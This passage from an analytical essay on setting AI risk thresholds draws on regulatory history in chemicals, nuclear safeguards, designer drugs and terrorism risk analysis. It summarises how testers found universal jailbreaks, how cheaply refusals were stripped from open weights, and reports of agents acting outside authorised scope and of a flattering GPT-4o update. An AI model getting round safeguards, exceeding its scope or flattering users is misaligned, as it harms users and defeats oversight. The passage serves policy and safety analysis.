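A task 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous, and nobody knows whether either growth rate will last. But if a regulator started a 20-month procedure expecting the slower rate and progress followed the faster one, the finished rule would be designed for models far weaker than those on sale.

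The pace may also be rising. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. It found that combined benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

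The same investigation shows how quickly a finding can age. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. By then, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August or September and one in September or October. The judgement about the July models may still be right, but they were no longer the company's newest.

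### Models outgrow their tests

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared in September 2020, when the best model scored about 44%. Two and a half years later, GPT-4 scored 86%. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that are difficult to answer even with a search engine, appeared in November 2023. Experts in the relevant fields scored about 70%, and OpenAI's o1 beat that score within ten months of the test's release. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a language test from 2018, in little over a year, so newer tests don't always become outdated faster than older ones.

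A score near the top of a test shows that a model can do those tasks, but not how much more it can do. This matters most when a developer uses the test to show that a model is still below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible approach when models score near the top of a test, but it relies on a report instead of the threshold.

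An inspector whose scale stops at 10 kg can buy a larger one that also reads in kilograms. But evaluators who write a harder benchmark have to work out what score on it corresponds to the old threshold, because the questions are different.

### Products that change after approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and it began to flatter people and agree with almost anything. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. The updated model was still called GPT-4o, but any earlier assessment of GPT-4o would have described a different model.

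New tools can also change what a system can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) cites two of OpenAI's assessments of biological weapons risk. OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk because it could help experts with planning. A few months later, it described versions of deep research without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Deep research is a system that browses the web and writes long reports, but it also used a newer model, so browsing was only part of the difference.

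CSIS recommends that government agencies require a new assessment after any material change in performance. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a model's abilities also depend on its prompts and tools. A customer can change these without telling the developer, who may not know that a new assessment is due.

Medical regulators have long dealt with changing products. In the United States, a drug company needs approval before it makes a major change to its manufacturing process. The Food and Drug Administration also lets makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on planned updates and the tests each update must pass. This works fairly well for software that reads X-rays, because it is clear what the updated version is supposed to do.

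### Open models catch up

A company that restricts a dangerous model can prevent misuse of that model, but it can't stop other developers from releasing an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

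If a company limits its model to vetted customers, and six months later another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the restriction has delayed wide access to those capabilities by six months. That delay can help a lot in cybersecurity, where software makers can use the time to find and fix flaws. It probably helps less with biological weapons, since governments need longer to prepare vaccines and treatments.

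The limit on Quinoline Yellow doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to every company that sells the dye in Europe, while an AI company's voluntary threshold applies only to its own models. Part of this problem therefore comes from leaving companies to set their own limits. A law could fix that part for future releases, but not for weights that people had already downloaded.

### Many small increases

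Once other capable models are available, a developer can argue that one more adds little risk. CSIS recommends that evaluators measure this marginal risk against the tools an attacker already has. The result depends on which tools are available at the time of the comparison.

Take again the company that lets a model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Assume that this chance is 1% without AI and that each new model adds 0.08 points:

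| Model | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08% | 0.08 points | 0.08 points |
| Second | 1.16% | 0.08 points | 0.16 points |
| Third | 1.24% | 0.08 points | 0.24 points |
| Fourth | 1.32% | 0.08 points | 0.32 points |
| Fifth | 1.40% | 0.08 points | 0.40 points |

Every model passes if the company compares it with the previous one, but only the first passes if the comparison is with a world without AI. With a new model every two months, the yearly chance would reach 1.96% after two years, almost double the original figure, without any release breaking the limit.

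Fisheries scientists have made a similar mistake. In 1995, Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of them treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they underestimated the long-term decline.

Two AI companies have avoided this in some of their thresholds by fixing the baseline. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines capture the cumulative increase across models. But as models improve, nearly all of them will exceed the threshold, and it will no longer help a company decide which new model needs special attention. The comparison also gets harder to test, because volunteers who use today's internet will find pages that AI wrote.

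Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI also considers what its competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Both baselines are useful. A company deciding whether to release its fifth model controls only the last 0.08 points, so it can reasonably ask about them. But the public faces all 0.40 points, for which no single company is responsible. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's newer risk reports are supposed to cover absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small. This would at least put the total on record.

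### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in about the last three months of that period. Several changes came shortly before or after a model approached one of the policy's limits.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubled the time allowed between tests to six months | It had finished a round of tests three days late |
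| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover | Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard |
| February 2026 | It rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder |
| April 2026 | It clarified what "doubling the rate of progress" meant | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
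| May 2026 | It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | It wanted the wording to track the threat better |

Some of these changes have good explanations. Anthropic said it lengthened the testing interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. But the longer interval also allowed Anthropic to test less often while its models were improving quickly.

Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, was the most controversial. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, each capability level came with safeguards that Anthropic considered necessary to keep risk acceptable. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would pause training if its models advanced beyond its ability to provide those safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic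 would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as capable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws, but this had happened only in part. The person who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that they were binding.

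Critics thought the earlier policy had been a promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations in which Anthropic's staff never suggested that the policy depended on what competitors did. Zvi reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. He described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company.

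The defence is a fair reading of the small print. But a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its commitment at about the time when that was becoming likely. Competitors' progress made pausing alone both less effective and more harmful to Anthropic, and the public can't tell which mattered more to the company.

### A threshold of twice the usual progress

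Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic would recognise that AI was speeding up AI research. The new threshold was an AI contribution large enough to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

The two readings differ widely. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while capability scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. But people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

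Under the clarified definition, Anthropic was close enough to the threshold for small disagreements to matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the report's private version and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After METR published its findings in November, its researcher Ajeya Cotra said it looked to her as though Anthropic had now crossed the threshold, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

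On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not believe had met the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

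Anthropic had a good reason to use forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over, and the company admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

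Anthropic declared this threshold met while the measurements were still ambiguous, which counts against the view that it simply rewrites its thresholds to avoid crossing them. But crossing this one also required less of the company than it once would have. The policy now calls for steps such as recording critical development work, strengthening security and testing alignment more systematically, and Anthropic did not have to pause. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

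### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed which dangers they track. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. Five months later, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both companies could see roughly the same models and research, so these changes probably reflect different judgements more than new measurements.

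Thresholds for cyberattacks differ even more. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI had two levels and DeepMind had one. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category, although the company kept testing for the ability. Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack on a corporate network, came about two months later, when Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

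*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, all of which provide for their own revision. Revision is necessary because a fixed threshold would soon become outdated as models change. But it also allows a company to change a threshold that its own model is approaching.

### Computers and designer drugs

In the 1990s, ordinary computers became powerful enough to exceed American export limits. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia a computer that could do more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer by surrounding it with tanks, because the government classed it as a supercomputer for export. After several increases, the limit reached 190,000 million in 2002, 27 times the original figure, and in 2006 officials replaced the formula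 because it suited newer designs poorly. The rules kept up with the market only because the government stopped controlling machines it had once considered dangerous, even though those machines could still do the same weapons calculations. An AI regulator who raised a threshold each time open models reached it would likewise stop controlling models once considered dangerous.

Drug lists fell behind because chemists could slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result legally. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, sellers switched to naphyrone, and Britain banned that in July. The EU's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014, about two a week. In 2016, Britain stopped relying on the list alone and banned the supply of almost any psychoactive substance, including newly altered ones, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A government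 review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers had taken over part of the trade, and use persisted among homeless people and prisoners.

Regulators can keep up with a changing hazard if they plan for it, as they do with flu vaccines. The World Health Organization recommends new strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere, and manufacturers can usually update an approved vaccine without repeating the full clinical trials. This works because the virus changes in familiar ways and the manufacturing method stays much the same. Reviewing AI thresholds every six months could work similarly if each new model were mostly a stronger version of the last, but it would miss a dangerous ability that nobody had yet written a test for.

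## What changes when users try to defeat the limit

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can find out what its developer has blocked and look for a way round it, whereas flu viruses mutate without any knowledge of the vaccine. Most of the methods described so far come from fields where the hazard doesn't respond to the limit. Strengthening a bridge doesn't change the likelihood of an earthquake, and Quinoline Yellow affects rat pups in the same way whatever number EFSA publishes.

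People can change their behavior to get around a limit. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers with money to hide split it into smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made this splitting a crime. An official who counted only the large deposits might have concluded that the amount of illicit money had fallen. Opponents can also wait for a better moment, switch to another target or keep trying until something works. The expected-harm formula treats the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success as fixed, but an opponent can change all three.

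### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2004, President Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed one in 2006 that covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The assessment used an event tree, as the Reactor Safety Study had, and experts estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and in 2008 advised DHS not to use it. Its committee saw a "fundamental problem" in representing terrorists' decisions only as random variables, which is how analysts treat natural disasters. Terrorists study the defences for weak points, so the probability that they choose a given attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The event tree also allowed for successive attacks, but the committee thought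 every assumption in it would change after the first attack.

The committee had other reasons too. It had found mathematical errors, and disease models far more detailed than the data could support. It wanted DHS to keep using event trees but add models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

Brown and Cox (2011) took the criticism further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showing how a risk estimate can become wrong when attackers learn it. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attackers see the ranking. They avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because those probably won't work, so they choose the third. The attacks that the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Other attackers might instead trust the experts and choose the top-ranked attack,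 in which case even a random ranking would come true.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attackers must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has 60%. Either would kill a million people. The defenders can afford to cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. As far as the defenders know, the attackers will choose B, so they should spend everything on B. But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, they use it, and if it won't, they try A:

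defend B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives saved

defend both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives saved

Without that research, the attackers would always choose B. Defending both would then save only 480,000 lives, and spending everything on B would be the right choice. The best defence therefore depends on what the attackers can learn, which the defenders may not know. Brown and Cox recommend listing the possibilities and choosing the defence with the best worst-case result.

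Records of past attacks can be just as misleading. Brown and Cox made up these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Defenders who saw only the totals in the bottom row would protect against A. But both groups succeed more often with B. A looks better in the totals because the skilled attackers nearly always chose it. If the new defences pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. An AI company studying its logs of past misuse could make the same mistake if it can't tell skilled users from unskilled ones.

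Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and four colleagues, who had argued in 2010 that expected consequences were a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a pump. Ezell and Collins then replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

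The counterexamples prove that the usual formula can mislead defenders, but they don't show how often it does. The alternatives also need much of the same missing information. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), game theory is limited by how well analysts understand what their adversaries know, want and have. A newer method, which models the choices of particular opponents, works better for analyzing a hostile state than opportunistic terrorists.

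Fifteen years after the review of the DHS assessment, the National Academies still considered adaptive adversaries a significant challenge, but they kept probabilistic risk assessment as one of several methods. They thought it could be more useful for narrow questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to register a given level of radiation. An AI developer can ask a similarly narrow question about how well one safeguard withstands attempts to defeat it.

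### Closing one route

Suppose attackers have two routes to the same harm. The first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 25%. A developer finds a safeguard that closes the first route completely.

| What the attackers can do | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the first route | 30% | 0% |
| Choose either route, with one attempt | 30% | 25% |
| Try both routes, if the two are independent | 47.5% | 25% |

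In the middle row, the safeguard works perfectly, but the risk falls by only a sixth, from 30% to 25%. An analyst who ignored the second route would conclude that the safeguard removed all 30 percentage points. Against attackers who would have tried both routes, the safeguard removes 22.5 points, because it lowers their chance of at least one success from 47.5% (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) to 25%.

Some attackers won't switch, because they don't know about the second route or lack the skill for it. If four in ten give up, the average chance of success in the middle row falls to 0.6 × 25%, or 15%. So an imperfect barrier may still be well worth having, but its value depends on the next-best route and who can use it. In AI, that route may be another company's model, which the developer's tests don't cover.

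### A thousand tries

Now take a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a reactor pump had the same failure rate and the plant needed it ten times a year, the chance of at least one failure in the year would be about 1%. The plant's design and operating conditions determine how often it needs the pump, so engineers can estimate that number from records. With an AI safeguard, the attackers decide how often to try, and a program can make a thousand attempts overnight.

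The attempts may not be independent. If a filter recognises a topic reliably, rewording the request a thousand times may still fail. But attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the user has about a 2% chance of succeeding. With 50 accounts, the same person is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance, so the effectiveness of this measure depends on how hard it is to open another account.

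People who find a way past an AI safeguard can also reuse it and share it, which has no equivalent when a pump wears out. The safeguard may then fail nearly every time for anyone who has the method. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of an AI safeguard. A better measure is how much work it takes to find the first reusable way past it.

### How long AI safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its expert testers take to find "universal jailbreaks", methods that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers have found one in every system they tested.

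Safeguards are getting better. For requests about biological misuse, AISI needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But if a jailbreak originally took ten minutes to find, a 40-fold increase would still bring the time to less than seven hours. The improvement also applies only to certain models and kinds of request, and AISI found large differences between systems.

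A result from 2026 suggests that cybersecurity safeguards were still at about that level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

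Most criminals would probably need longer than the six hours AISI's testers took, because the testers are experts who do this for a living. But that was only one team's time, and a better or luckier team might have needed an hour. As with tests of ability, a week without a success shows only that those testers didn't find a method that week.

This matters for any threshold that accounts for safeguards, as capability thresholds did in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. A model could cross such a threshold months after its release because someone posted a working jailbreak online, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Likewise, the 42% reduction in harm that Anterola and colleagues assumed for safety filters depends on how many people can bypass them, which can change overnight.

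A company that relies on safeguards to stay within a limit should therefore state who tried to break them, for how long and with what access, and how quickly it can repair a failure. It also has to keep testing the safeguards after release, preferably using people who want to break them. In the 2008 review, the National Academies similarly said that, in studying bioterrorism, a "red team" that plays the terrorists and tries to win helps to show how defenders would respond to each kind of attack.

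Publishing every detail of a limit would also help attackers. If a company announced that it closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests, careful attackers would stop at 19, just as some bank customers have kept cash deposits under $10,000 to avoid being reported. The company could instead publish the level of harm it considers unacceptable and show the detection rules only to an outside auditor.

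In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside their authorised scope in 10 of 122 runs that AISI reviewed, so the AI system itself may adapt, as well as the people using it. Jackson and colleagues note that existing methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and don't account for an AI system acting on its own.

### Open weights can't be repaired

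OpenAI could update GPT-5.5's safeguards because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Suppose someone finds a new way past a model's safeguards every six months, and the developer takes a week to fix each one. A model that people can reach only through the developer's service would be exposed for about two weeks a year. If the developer had published the weights, the first method would keep working on every downloaded copy, because the developer couldn't update those copies.

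Open-source software has a similar problem, and programmers manage it fairly well by publishing a fix. Most people who run a web server want the fix, because the flaw puts them at risk. But a flaw in an AI model's safeguards mainly puts other people at risk, and someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install the fix.

Users of open weights may not need to find a flaw, since they can alter the model itself. In 2023, researchers reported removing nearly all the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. The weights don't include safeguards that the developer runs as separate software, such as filters and account checks. The developer also can't see what people ask the model, so it may never learn that a safeguard has failed.

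Some researchers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model instead. In 2025, a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier protections had withstood. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it with the question. This looks like the most promising approach for open-weight models, because it leaves less hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover. It works best when developers can separate that knowledge from the rest, which is harder with programming skills.

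A developer that publishes weights therefore has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without its safeguards, including any that users could remove years later. Releasing the model first through a controlled service gives the developer time to learn how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights, which it can't recall afterwards.

### Plutonium, precursors and user accounts

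Nuclear inspectors also face opponents, some of them governments with large budgets. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting the declared ones. In 1997, the agency adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. In countries that accept it, inspectors have access to more places and can take environmental samples.

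A government can't make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even if it moves its work to another building. In a comment quoted by the National Academies, the US National Nuclear Security Administration divides the path to a nuclear attack into acquiring, processing, fabricating and using the material. Attackers who can't acquire the material can't complete the later stages. Making it takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide completely. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated the building before they could take samples. Inspectors can miss highly enriched uranium because it gives off little radiation and shielding can hide it at a border, but they have several chances to notice it.

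Controls on chemical precursors, the ingredients of weapons or illegal drugs, are weaker because many of them are common and chemists can often substitute one for another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through companies it controlled, made the nerve agent sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995.

That same year, American authorities shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. The controls worked until producers found other supplies.

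| Hazard | What an attacker must obtain | How defenders watch it | Ways round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Material accounts, seals, cameras, samples | Undeclared sites |
| Chemical weapon or illegal drug | Ingredients, often with substitutes | Licences, sales records, inspections | Front companies, other ingredients |
| AI model on the developer's service | An account | Identity checks, monitoring of requests | False identities, jailbreaks, another model |
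| AI model with open weights | A copy of the file | No central point to watch | None needed |

An AI developer that keeps its weights secure does have something like the nuclear bottleneck, because every request passes through its computers. It can check who its customers are, limit the most sensitive abilities to vetted users, and look for suspicious patterns. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over about ten days, but by then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

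Monitoring AI use can flag many innocent people because so many people use AI for ordinary purposes, a problem that plutonium accounting mostly avoids. At least 700 million people use the leading systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them, or 7,000 people, attempts something seriously harmful, and that monitoring catches 95% of these attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag 6,650 attackers and about 700,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be an attacker. Reviewers would have to examine the cases further before closing accounts, and an attacker might finish in that time.

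All of these checks also depend on nobody stealing the weights, because the developer cannot monitor or repair a stolen copy or a published one. The weights therefore have to stay secure against the most capable attackers for as long as the model is dangerous, including the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic left out of its ASL-3 standard.

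## Why dual use makes a list of dangerous items hard to write

Developers would have less need to watch their users if they could list a model's dangerous abilities and remove them. Regulators do roughly this with some physical hazards. A list works best when the dangerous items are few, an inspector can name and recognise each one, and they have so little legitimate use that restricting them does almost no harm. The nerve agent sarin meets all three conditions, and a country can give it up without losing any medicine, plastic or fertiliser.

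### From nerve agents to bulk chemicals

Under OPCW's criteria, legitimate use helps decide which of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules a chemical belongs in. The controls weaken as that use grows:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Phosgene |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Some, on a modest scale | Often large |
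| Where inspectors may go | Any declared production facility | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Sites above 200 tonnes a year |
| Exports | Only to members, for limited purposes | Only to members | Also to non-members, with a certificate of end use |

The inspection levels for the first two schedules come from UK government guidance (2016). The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and that the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

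The amount that triggers an inspection is 20,000 times as large for Schedule 3 chemicals as it is under the strictest Schedule 2 limit, even though phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War.

Even Schedule 1 needed an exception for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that food laboratories use in tiny amounts to test whether shellfish are safe to eat. In 1999, members dropped the 30-day notice period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 mg of the toxin.

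A list can also cover more than its individual names. Some entries describe a whole family of molecules, and a chemist who knows a molecule's structure can determine whether it belongs. Beyond Schedule 3, members must also declare plants that make large amounts of certain unlisted organic chemicals. According to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the purpose is to identify plants that could make warfare agents or their ingredients. At that point the convention is no longer tracking a dangerous substance. It is tracking a general ability to make things, and it does so lightly, because that ability is the chemical industry. (The convention's separate definition of chemical weapons depends on purpose.)

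### One ability for a whole field

A general-purpose AI model would come after those chemical plants on the scale. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and that each use raises its own concerns, such as unsuitable content or leaks of client information. If regulators followed the convention's pattern, they would put the lightest controls on the most useful abilities, even if those were also the most dangerous.

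Developers also can't cleanly remove an ability from a finished model. A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge range of text, and this builds a single internal representation that it uses for every task. No separate block of parameters holds its knowledge of virology. Developers can train the model to refuse questions about viruses, but the knowledge mostly stays. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods for making open models resist tampering.

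### Finding a flaw to fix it or to use it

Security researchers look for flaws in software and often write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real and find out how serious it is. Attackers do the same work up to this point, but then they break in, while researchers report the flaw to the people who maintain the software.

A flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, shows how little separates legitimate and harmful uses. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and the company says its Claude model wrote a working exploit. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the main Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but two large distributors still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw scans that appeared to be searching for the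 flaw. Hackaday had not seen widespread attacks.

In the same month, OpenAI had an unreleased model search the core of Linux for flaws. The model produced 948 working exploits that would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. They cost about $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,300 each, while a well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the Linux developers, but the same search run by a criminal would have produced a stockpile of exploits.

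Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that nearly every company treats the discovery of exploits for previously unknown flaws as a major sign that a model has become dangerous. But defenders want this ability too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cyber agency and its emergency response team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. If a list of banned abilities had included finding unknown flaws, it would have prevented this review.

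Some harmful requests contain nothing technical. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of phishing. A phishing email may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

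### Failed experiments and toxic molecules

Biologists spend much of their time finding out why experiments failed. A student, a vaccine developer and someone trying to make a weapon may all need to know why their cells keep dying. Growing a virus is not suspicious in itself either, since flu vaccine manufacturers grow influenza virus in millions of hens' eggs. The virology test on which models outscore experts largely tests this kind of troubleshooting, so a model with a higher score is more useful to medicine but also a greater biosecurity risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped.

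Narrow systems can have the same problem. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company that used AI to design medicines. Its software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers set it to favor them instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones.

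The researchers made none of these molecules, and a prediction of toxicity may be wrong. Anyone who wanted to make one would still need ingredients, equipment and skill. But the dangerous ability was predicting toxicity, which a drug company can't give up because it needs the predictions to avoid poisoning patients. The convention's schedules list VX, but they cover molecules that nobody has thought of only if those molecules fall into a listed family.

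### A filter that is right 99% of the time

If developers can't list dangerous abilities, they can try to recognise dangerous requests. Suppose that users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

harmful requests stopped: 0.99 × 100 = 99

legitimate requests stopped: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful, even if nobody disguises a request to get past the filter. Account monitoring has the same weakness, but a filter blocks a request before anyone can review it.

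Reducing the false alarms helps a lot, if the filter can still catch 99% of the harmful requests:

| Share of legitimate requests wrongly stopped | Number wrongly stopped | Harmful share of all stopped requests |
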